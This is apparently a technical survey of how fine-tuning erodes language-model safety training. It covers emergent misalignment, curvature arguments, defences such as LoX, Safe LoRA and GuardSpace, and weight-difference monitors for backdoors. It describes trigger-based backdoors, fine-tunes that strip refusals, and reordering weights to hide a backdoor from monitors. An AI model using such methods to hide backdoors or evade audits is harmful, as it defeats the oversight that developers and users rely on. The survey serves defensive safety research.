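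The amount of damage doesn't depend on rank in any simple way either. In the table above, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning in every comparison. Similarly, *SPQR* (2025) found that image-generation models lost more safety after harmless fine-tuning when their LoRA adapters had higher rank. But when Springer and colleagues trained on explicitly harmful data, LoRA made both of their models more harmful than full fine-tuning did. None of these comparisons isolates rank, because changing the rank or the method usually also changes the size of the update.

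### Emergent misalignment from rank-one adapters

A model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as programs with hidden security flaws, may give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and a change along a single direction can be enough to cause it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B with one rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice.

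They then trained the model on safe advice, followed by risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were similar, risky training could misalign the model again. The adapter's direction turned sharply during the first phase of training but not in later phases, so a sharp turn is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

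Rao and colleagues also saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly changes how a model answers harmless questions, so a rank-one adapter that causes it does not necessarily stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

Two groups have tested how adapter rank affects emergent misalignment from insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found less misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B as the rank increased:

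| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

The proposed explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already represents. The pattern did not appear in models with 7 or 14 billion weights, where misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank.

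Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed much the same explanation after testing 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of the same model. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. The overall rate was only around 2%, and two questions produced most of the effect. Both studies found less misalignment at high ranks, but their results differ on whether it is most common at the lowest rank.

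Full fine-tuning on other data also causes emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, after which about 22% of its answers were misaligned. When they kept only the leading directions of this update, misalignment increased with the number of directions and approached the full update's rate by 256 directions. They conclude that the update's effect is high-rank, but keeping more directions also makes the update larger, which may explain some of the increase.

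Drake and Eberstadt tested size more directly for insecure code. They repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, to see whether smaller updates would produce the misalignment seen with LoRA. Misalignment stayed at or below 1.1% at every penalty strength, but at the strongest, the model also stopped learning to write insecure code. The test shows that shrinking a full fine-tuning update doesn't reproduce the effect of LoRA, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant. A fuller test would also vary the size of LoRA updates at a fixed rank.

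They found that fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on code moved its activations back towards those of the base model. The size of this drift relative to the total change was about the same whether the code was secure or insecure and whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. The drift did not produce emergent misalignment by itself. All the runs used a plain text format instead of the model's usual chat format, which may have caused some of the drift.

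### Small updates and random updates

Safety training may be easy to erase because its update is small. In Altaf's measurements of OLMo 2, preference training changed the weights far less than the supervised stage before it. Later fine-tuning could easily make a larger change. If safety training stops once the model refuses reliably, the model may also favor refusal over compliance by only a small margin, which a small change could reverse.

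But size cannot be the whole explanation, because most large updates would barely overlap with the safety update. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, which has about 17 million weights, a random update ten times as large as the safety update would typically weaken or strengthen it by only about 0.2%. According to Springer and colleagues, Wei's group also found that changing a random 3% of the weights had a negligible effect on safety, unlike changing the 3% or so that mattered mainly for refusals.

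This robustness has limits. Altaf's random updates, which were as large as those from real post-training, ruined a model's ability to do mathematics. Wei's group matched the number of weights changed but not necessarily the size of the change. Even so, small random changes seem to leave safety intact, which raises the question of why fine-tuning on harmless data erodes it.

### How curvature could bend training towards safety directions

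Springer and colleagues offer an answer based on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. They collect all n weights of the aligned model into one vector, θ*, and write Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes. They measure the loss of safety as the average fall in the log-probability of ideal answers to a set of prompts. If the aligned model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers, the first-order effect of changing the weights is zero. For small changes, that leaves

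loss of safety ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to a change in the weights. Springer and colleagues assume that nearly all of this sensitivity lies in d directions, where d is far smaller than n. This makes F approximately low-rank, but the safety update need not be, because a single direction across all the weights can have full rank within each matrix, as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments.

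A random update should almost entirely miss these directions. On average, a fraction d/n of its squared length lies in a given d-dimensional subspace, where n is the number of weights. With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in a million.

Fine-tuning, however, follows a gradient that changes as the weights move. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of that loss. For very small steps, the weights at time t satisfy

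θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) Hg + terms of order t³.

Suppose the initial direction, −g, has no component in the sensitive subspace, but Hg does. Movement into the subspace then grows as t². Because the loss of safety is quadratic in that movement, it grows as t⁴:

loss of safety ≈ (γ²/8) t⁴.

Here γ is the length of Hg's sensitive component after weighting by the square root of F. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, so the loss stays tiny at first and then seems to appear suddenly.

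A model with two weights, x and y, shows how the training path bends. Let the loss of safety be ½λy² and the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy, starting from x = y = 0. The first step changes only x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training begins to move y. After a short training time t, x ≈ t and y ≈ ct²/2, so the loss of safety is about λc²t⁴/8.

The loss of safety grows as t⁴ only if the initial gradient almost entirely misses the sensitive direction. If training also moves y directly at a small rate ε, then y ≈ εt + ct²/2. The first term is larger until t reaches 2ε/c, so the loss of safety starts out growing as t², and doubling the training time multiplies the loss by about 4 instead of 16.

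Direct overlap of this kind is a simpler explanation for the erosion. Ponkshe and colleagues found above-chance overlap between alignment and mathematics updates, which is some evidence for it. But they did not measure overlap with the sensitive directions of F, so their result doesn't establish which mechanism causes the erosion.

The published proof of the quartic law also has a gap. Its lower bound on the loss of safety subtracts an error term of order t³, which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01). Unless the constants compensate, the bound is negative and doesn't establish that any safety is lost.

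Part of the gap can be closed, because the loss of safety cannot be negative under the theory's assumptions. If F has exactly zero sensitivity along g, the t³ term must therefore vanish too. But the curvature of the model's answers along g then also contributes at order t⁴, and it can strengthen the predicted effect or cancel it. The fourth power is therefore plausible when the initial gradient has no component in the sensitive directions, but γ alone does not determine how much safety the model loses.

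The sensitive directions can rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues extend the law to this case only if the curvature effect outweighs the rotation. They also assume gradient descent with very small steps rather than Adam. Their analysis is limited to the beginning of training, so the law does not cover the later recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed.

The experiments test the assumptions more than the law. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. But an estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration was guaranteed. The sensitivity measurements by Guo and colleagues, also based on 100 safety examples, have the same limitation.

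In a second test, Springer and colleagues calculated ΔθᵀFΔθ, in compressed form, for models they had fine-tuned on seven datasets. After full fine-tuning, most of the datasets that made the models more harmful had higher scores than the harmless ones. The score increases with the square of the update's size, so a high score could reflect a large update rather than one that pointed towards safety directions. After LoRA training, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness.

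Neither test tracked the loss of safety over time. Neither checked whether curvature caused the overlap, because measuring γ would have required too much computation. A direct test of the law would measure the loss of safety at many early steps and check whether it grows roughly sixteenfold each time the number of steps doubles.

### Late layers and first tokens

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the late layers that turn recognition into a refusal, which they call a failure of "routing". After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the strongest sensitivity of refusals to the weights of one matrix in the final layer had increased 11-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers.

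They also decoded the model's internal state after each layer to see which words it favoured at the start of an answer. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still became more likely through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and further. This supports the idea that the model kept some of its tendency to refuse.

Their test of the final layer is weaker evidence of late damage than it appears. Copying the state after that layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal over compliance. But that state already combines the results of all the layers, and only a normalisation and the conversion to word scores remain, so replacing it would restore almost the whole lead wherever the damage was. Replacing the state after earlier layers had less effect, which is consistent with both late damage and damage spread over many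 layers.

Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. This could mean that the model still recognised harm, or that refusing is easy to learn from scratch. Giving the same few examples to a model without earlier safety training would help separate the two explanations.

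Another explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, so fine-tuning that changes how answers begin can remove the refusal without changing much else.

The training method partly determines how far safety extends into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe answers at each token. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with the paper's staged version of DPO, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO.

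*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) links the two accounts. As a harmful answer continues, the model's internal signal that the content is harmful becomes clearer. The signal is strongest at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the words of the answer itself. A model can therefore still detect harm after it has started to comply.

Guo and colleagues tested how much the opening words matter by making fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with a refusal phrase, without changing their weights. Compliance fell from 60% to 2% in the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 86% to 35% in the model with 256. Changing the opening words was almost enough to restore the first model's refusals, but the second model often complied even after an apology.

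## Defences that protect a safety subspace

If safety depended on a few directions that did little else, a developer could strengthen those directions, or keep later training away from them, with almost no side effects. Several defences assume this, so their results are also evidence for or against it. Many of them take the safety directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base model, but that difference also contains everything else the aligned model learned.

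### Strengthening the leading directions

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, change the weights before release, so their defence doesn't depend on the cooperation of whoever trains the model next. For each weight matrix, they

1. subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get the safety update, ΔW;
2. take its SVD and keep only the first k pieces, ΔW_k;
3. add those pieces to the aligned weights again, with a weight of α.

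The resulting weights are W_base + ΔW + αΔW_k. With the main settings, k = 6 and α = 1.25, six directions per matrix become 2.25 times as strong as they were after safety training.

They chose k with a truncation test, which is more informative about rank than the defence itself. After aligning Llama-2-7B with DPO, they looked for the smallest k at which W_base + ΔW_k was as safe as the aligned model. Six directions were enough for the model aligned on 65,600 preference pairs, and three for the others. In the first model, even the top ten directions held only about 15% of the update's energy, so a small part of a long-tailed update was enough to stop harmful answers to the 100 test requests. But low attack success doesn't show that a truncated model still answers other questions well, and a comparison with DPO on harmless preferences would be needed to show that the result is specific to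 safety.

Perin and colleagues also measured how prominent the leading directions remain after further training. Let P be the projection onto the k leading output directions of ΔW, and let ΔW_ft be the update from later fine-tuning. They define

R_align = ‖PΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖ and R_ft = ‖P(ΔW + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW + ΔW_ft‖.

A ratio R_ft/R_align below 1 means the safety directions make up a smaller share of the total change than before. The table gives this ratio for k = 10 after training on GSM8K, calculated from the averages of R_ft and R_align over all matrices.

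| Preference pairs used for alignment | R_ft / R_align | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.56 | 15% |

The paper is inconsistent about the first row. Its discussion gives 33% for the model aligned on 22,500 pairs and 15% for the one aligned on 65,600, but another comparison gives 47% and 11%. If 33% is right, the first three models were about equally vulnerable and only the last differed much.

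Perin and colleagues take the falling ratio as evidence that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace, but the ratio also falls when fine-tuning leaves that subspace untouched. If ΔW_ft lies entirely outside it and is unrelated to ΔW, then

R_ft / R_align = 1 / √(1 + s²),

where s is the size of ΔW_ft relative to ΔW. A later update 2.3 times as large as the safety update gives about 0.40, and one 1.5 times as large gives about 0.55, which nearly matches the extremes in the table. Longer safety training probably produces a larger ΔW, so the ratio could track robustness through size alone.

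The defence worked well on the Llama model with the most safety training. The last column shows a common alternative, in which the person fine-tuning the model adds some safety examples to the data.

| Later training data | Attack success, no defence | LoX | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
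| 10 examples that teach total obedience | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

GSM8K accuracy after training was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it. The result for the obedience examples averages three very different runs (12%, 38% and 77%). LoX barely helped Mistral-7B against Alpaca, where attack success stayed at 66% or more. It also made the Llama model with the least safety training more vulnerable to the obedience examples.

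LoX also made the most thoroughly aligned Llama model less helpful before any further training. The model's helpfulness score fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and some of its replies to harmful requests were shortened to just "No".

Strengthening the whole update made the model incoherent at α = 1.25, while strengthening six directions did not. This is weak evidence against the tail because the two edits differ in size. Even at α = 1, strengthening the whole update changes the weights more than twice as much as strengthening six directions at α = 1.25. At α = 0.5, strengthening the whole update gave the best protection against the obedience examples, with attack success of 51% compared with 98% for six directions. The directions LoX strengthens must strongly affect refusals, but they can also affect other behavior. LoX may work simply by making the model prefer refusal by a wider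 margin.

### Projecting later updates onto the alignment difference

Other defences restrict the fine-tuning update, so they suit a company that offers fine-tuning as a service better than an open model that anyone can train. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, first train ordinary LoRA adapters. For each adapted matrix, they take the difference V between the aligned and base weights and form the projection

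C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

CΔW is the part of the adapter's update, ΔW, whose outputs lie in the column space of V. If the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW. This assumes that the harm from later training lies mostly outside the alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are evidence against this, because in their models the alignment directions preserved more of that harm than random directions did.

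A more basic problem with the formula is that the projection changes nothing if V is square and has full rank, because then C = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I. Updates from full training practically always have full strict rank, and the matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square. Yet they report that after training on 100 harmful examples, harmfulness on a five-point scale was 1.18 with this projection and 4.66 with ordinary LoRA. An exact calculation could not have produced that reduction. Numerical error is a plausible cause, because V has many weak directions and inverting VᵀV magnifies errors along them.

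Their default method avoids the inverse by using C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which isn't a projection. It multiplies the part of the update along V's i-th output direction by ‖V‖pᵢ, where pᵢ is that direction's share of V's energy. This can remove almost the whole update. For example, if ‖V‖ is 2 and the top direction holds 5% of the energy, the factor is 0.1 for that direction and about 0.0005 for a typical direction in a 4096-wide matrix.

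The results after training on harmful examples fit that explanation. With every adapter modified, Llama-2-7B-Chat apparently returned to its original state. It scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 for general quality, compared with 1.058 and 6.31 before any fine-tuning, and its attack success rate was the same as the original, 3.03%.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because the model also had a useful task to learn. Hsu and colleagues trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples and modified only the seven least similar adapters, about 11% of the total. Attack success fell from 45% to 9%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, still far above the original model's 34%. So most of the harm here depended on a small part of the update. Deleting those seven adapters outright would show whether the alignment directions contributed to the drop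 in attack success.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, apply the constraint during training. They use the same projection and add a penalty to the training loss:

λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖².

The penalty discourages any movement away from the alignment direction. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. On GSM8K, the penalty cut harmful answers from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. On news classification, harmful answers fell from 17.6% to 4.0% with no change in accuracy.

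In support of the method, Yang and colleagues report that Llama-2 tolerated a change about 13 times as large along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful training. They also found that harmful updates were nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.0006. But random updates were nearly perpendicular too, with a similarity of 0.0085, and the paper illustrates that safety survives moderate random changes. So being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes an update harmful.

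The penalty's effect depends on how one reads the formula. Taken literally, the penalty is zero when V is square and has full rank. If the alignment direction is instead a single direction in the space of all the entries of a matrix, nearly every possible update is almost perpendicular to it, and the penalty is close to λ‖ΔW‖². That would pull the model back towards its starting weights, which protects safety training of any rank.

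In an ablation, penalising movement along the alignment direction instead left harmful answers common. This seems to show that the direction matters, but it could also happen if that movement is only a tiny part of the update, because penalising it would then have little effect. A plain penalty on the size of the update would be a better control.

### Leaving the response to harmful inputs unchanged

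*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardSpace, a two-part method that starts from the inputs to each layer when the model processes harmful prompts.

The first part tries to keep safety-sensitive components of the weights frozen. It collects a layer's inputs on 520 harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix X, then takes the SVD of W·XXᵀ, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Multiplying by XXᵀ emphasises the parts of W that respond to those prompts. The strongest components stay frozen. The method undoes the multiplication by XXᵀ for the weakest 128 and uses the result as the starting values of a LoRA adapter BA.

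The second part restricts the adapter with a projection P, built from another 520 harmful prompts. P projects onto the null space of the layer's inputs on those prompts, which is the set of directions in which the inputs have no component. The layer then uses BAP in place of BA. Since PX = 0 for these inputs X, the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output on them, whatever values training gives A and B.

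An exact null space may not exist. Even at ten tokens each, 520 prompts produce 5,200 input vectors, more than the 4,096 input dimensions of an attention matrix in Llama-2-7B. If those vectors span every dimension, the only exact solution is P = 0, so a practical version has to ignore directions in which harmful inputs have only small components.

An ablation on GSM8K, again with 10% harmful examples, separates the two parts:

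| Starting values of adapter | Null-space projection | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Least safety-sensitive components | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Least safety-sensitive components | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Freezing the sensitive components did almost nothing for safety by itself. Ordinary LoRA also freezes all the original weights, and the harm comes from what the adapter adds to them. An adapter that starts in harmless directions can still move out of them during training.

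The full method also worked on other models. On GSM8K, harmful answers fell from 30.0% to 3.2% for Qwen-2-7B and from 50.0% to 2.8% for Gemma-2-9B, with accuracy within about a point of ordinary LoRA. Gemma is a weak test of whether the method preserves learning, though, because its accuracy fell from 77.2% before training to about 70% afterwards with either method.

This success is weak evidence about the rank of the safety update. In the earlier example, the safety update ΔW = 0.1 I has full rank, but protecting the single input direction h would be enough, because (ΔW + E)h is still 0.1h if every later update E satisfies Eh = 0. The method needs harmful inputs to occupy a limited set of directions, leaving enough other directions for learning the new task.

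It also holds up better than one might expect against Springer and colleagues' argument that curvature turns training towards safety directions absent from the first gradient. In the earlier example with two weights, holding y at zero throughout training would keep the loss of safety at zero, because the sensitive direction stays the same. A constraint fixed at the start fails when the sensitive directions rotate or when it didn't cover them all. GuardSpace's constraint stays exact for the recorded inputs however far the weights move, but new harmful prompts may have components outside the protected directions. Coverage mattered in practice, as 24.8% of answers were harmful with only 120 prompts, compared with 4–6% with more than about 220.

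### Changing coordinates before freezing

WSR-Tune, a method from 2026, expresses a model's weights in new coordinates before freezing some of the entries. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* argues that safety is spread over many individual weights but may be more concentrated in other coordinates. For each layer, WSR-Tune takes the principal directions of the inputs produced by harmful prompts and refusals, makes them the columns of a matrix U, and writes the weights as WU. It then freezes the 10% of entries in WU to which the loss on safety examples is most sensitive and trains the rest.

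On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K, average attack success over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak was 20.8% after ordinary full fine-tuning and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. On the 13-billion-weight version, attack success fell from 10.0% to 1.4% while accuracy rose from 45.9% to 49.6%. The reduction in attack success was smaller on newer models, where the rate was already lower without the defence. On Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, it fell from 3.6% to 2.7%.

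On the smaller Llama model, freezing the most safety-sensitive entries of the ordinary weights reduced attack success to 9.2%, with accuracy of 40.4%, so most of the benefit didn't require new coordinates. WSR-Tune reduced attack success to 6.9%, but changing its output coordinates arbitrarily, which adds no information about safety, raised this to between 8.2% and 8.4%. Its advantage over freezing ordinary weights is therefore not much larger than the effect of an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The advantage was much larger in a separate comparison on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where attack success was 14.7% with WSR-Tune and 34.0% with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen.

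Freezing 1% of the entries in the new coordinates worked as well as freezing 10%, which suggests that a small set of coefficients matters most for refusals. But these coefficients are not exclusive to safety. On held-out examples, the protected directions captured 53% of the energy of safety inputs and 36% of the energy of GSM8K inputs, compared with 32% and 29% in ordinary coordinates. The paper acknowledges that the new coordinates improve the separation but leave it far from complete.

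### Comparing defences at equal accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by performance on the new task before they compare safety, because a defence that prevents a model from learning anything will fully preserve its safety. They applied this rule to Safe LoRA, choosing the checkpoint with the highest task accuracy for each method. The table shows six of their 16 combinations of model and task.

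| Model and task | LoRA accuracy | LoRA harmful answers | Safe LoRA accuracy | Safe LoRA harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science problems | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes/no questions | 90.8% | 7.8% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
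| Qwen3 8B, science problems | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers in 11 of the 16 combinations, but only five of those 11 showed no loss of accuracy. Choosing the safest checkpoint instead would have been misleading. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, only 2.5% of that checkpoint's answers were harmful, but its accuracy was 49.7%, barely above the 45.9% before fine-tuning.

AsFT's penalty appears to have prevented learning in some of the WSR-Tune paper's experiments. On harder mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached 25.3% accuracy with ordinary LoRA and 5.7% with AsFT, while attack success fell only from 5.8% to 3.4%. The paper's main comparison understates this loss because it compares AsFT, which used LoRA, with full fine-tuning, which reached only 12.1%. The paper also ranks methods by adding the change in accuracy to the reduction in attack success, which gives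 a percentage point of each equal weight.

LoX passes a rough version of the test. Perin and colleagues trained their best-aligned Llama model at several learning rates, with and without LoX, and kept the most accurate GSM8K checkpoint in each condition. Accuracy was 33% with LoX and 34% without it, while attack success was 5% with LoX and 16% without it. On Dolly, the most helpful checkpoints scored 2.89 with LoX and 3.03 without it, with attack success of 33% and 60%. At nearly equal capability, the Dolly model with six strengthened directions per matrix still answered a third of the harmful requests. A matched test of rank would add the same amount of change along six random directions, or six from the tail of the safety update, and compare the resulting models at the same accuracy.

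## Reading a weight difference to learn what fine-tuning taught

The defences above use the leading directions of ΔW to preserve what safety training taught. An auditor can use the same directions to find out what a model has learned. The auditor has the weights from before and after fine-tuning but not the training data, which many developers keep private even when they publish the model.

Test prompts can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. If a backdoor's trigger is an unusual string, a tester will probably never type it, and the model will behave normally throughout the test. But the training that created the backdoor changed the weights, so ΔW contains that change even if nobody uses the trigger. The change is still hard to recognise among millions of other changed numbers.

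### Monitoring the directions an update writes to

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes a monitor that needs no examples of the hidden behaviour. A language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector through two matrices, the last one in the attention part and the last one in the feed-forward block.

Suppose a trigger gives one of these matrices an input that lines up closely with v₃, the third input direction of its ΔW. The update then adds a large multiple of u₃ to the residual stream, and someone who monitors the stream along u₃ can notice this without knowing the trigger. The method has four steps:

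1. Take the SVD of ΔW for the two writing matrices in each layer.
2. Keep the 20 leading output directions of each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01.

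After flagging an input, the monitor widens its range to include that input. The published detection rates therefore apply only to the first input with a given trigger. A second input with the same trigger could go undetected unless the operator stops the range from updating.

One test model had been trained on poisoned human feedback, so it complied with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The twelfth-strongest output direction of one attention matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It separated the two groups when they supplied 313 triggered prompts but failed with 10, and an auditor would normally have no triggered prompts.

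### How many conversations the monitor needs

A monitor with over a thousand ranges will sometimes flag harmless inputs. Suppose it has recorded n − 1 ordinary conversations and another one arrives from the same source. For a given direction, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest similarity, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/n. The same holds for the lowest similarity. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most

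2t/n.

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing at most 1% false alarms requires 256,000 conversations. The actual implementation skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions, but it keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the assistant's, which doubles the number of possible records. Strictly, the guarantee then requires 464,000 conversations.

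Measured false-alarm rates are much lower than the bound. For Llama 3.1 8B they were roughly between 200/n and 500/n, so 20,000 to 50,000 conversations would be enough for a rate of 1%. The bound sums the rates over all directions as if every false alarm came from a different conversation, but one strange conversation probably produces record values along many directions at once.

The bound also assumes that later inputs resemble the recorded ones. This did not cause problems on MMLU. Its exam questions are unlike ordinary chats, but the monitors for backdoored models flagged well under 1% of the questions.

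### Backdoors and unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The table shows how many triggered inputs the monitor had flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four different kinds | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
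| LoRA | Any of three words | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | One string | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper's stated detection rates of 93% to 100% leave out the LoRA model with three trigger words. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that model's lower rate to two of the words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the ordinary conversations and therefore widened the normal ranges. But when they trained another model with three rare trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 69.7% of triggered inputs. That model was somewhat incoherent, so it may not be a fair comparison.

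The tests on full fine-tuning favour the monitor, because half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the model had to learn. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a different dataset that produced incoherent models, the monitor flagged 99% of inputs with the single-word trigger but only 56% and 73% of inputs with the other two kinds of trigger. The models with poisoned feedback are a harder test, since their ΔW also includes the changes from the rest of the training that turned a base model into an assistant.

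A second set of tests used models that developers had trained to forget a topic, a procedure called unlearning. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about the forgotten topic for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95% for one trained to block harmful content, and 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan had removed the forgotten topic from the conversations that set the normal ranges, which an auditor who doesn't know the topic couldn't do.

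### Why the base weights are needed

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without subtracting the base weights, taking the SVD of the fine-tuned matrix W itself. They tested it on the five models with poisoned feedback and narrowed the normal ranges slightly so that more inputs would fall outside them. The monitor flagged all triggered inputs for two models, 45% and 43% for two others, and 7% for the last. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, so it did worse than chance on the last model. With subtraction, it had flagged at least 99% of triggered inputs for every model, with false alarms below 1%.

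The leading directions of W mostly reflect pretraining, and a backdoor appears among them only if it is strong enough or happens to align with them. Subtracting the base model's weights removes what the two models share, but only if the auditor has the right base model and both sets of weights list their internal units in the same order. An auditor could easily choose the wrong base, as the OLMo 2 checkpoints showed. An attacker could also reorder the units deliberately. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) confirm in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this hides a backdoor from methods of this kind. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the reordering would be visible, because it makes the weight difference unusually large.

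### Audits of released models

The same directions can help an auditor explore a model before anyone uses it. The auditor reads the recorded conversations that produced the highest and lowest similarity along each direction. This works only if the behaviour occurs somewhere in the recorded conversations, so it will miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from them. Monitoring, which flags unusual inputs, instead requires the trigger to be absent, because a trigger in the recorded conversations becomes part of the normal range.

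The unlearned models provide a simple check. Among the extreme conversations for the model trained to forget Harry Potter, 94 mentioned him by name, compared with 2 and 4 for the two models trained to forget other things.

Zhong and Raghunathan then audited OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each instruction-tuned version with its base. They ran a million conversations through each model. For each end of each direction, they had GPT-5.1 summarise ten of the most extreme conversations in at most ten words. The table gives the percentage of directions whose summaries contained certain keywords.

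| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mathematics or formulas | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Steps | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Translation | 3.6% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Politics | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in 77% and 70% of their answers, compared with 30% for OLMo, which suggests that Qwen and Llama work in steps more often. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's lead fits the summaries, but OLMo's lead over Llama does not. Neither test included the base models, so the results don't show that fine-tuning introduced these habits.

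Because OLMo's training data is public, Zhong and Raghunathan could check more directly. They sampled 3,000 examples from the model's supervised and preference data and had a language model classify them by topic.

| Topic | Share of SFT data | Share of DPO data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.6% | 7.3% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.1% | 0.5% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.8% | 15 |
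| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Poetry | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3 |
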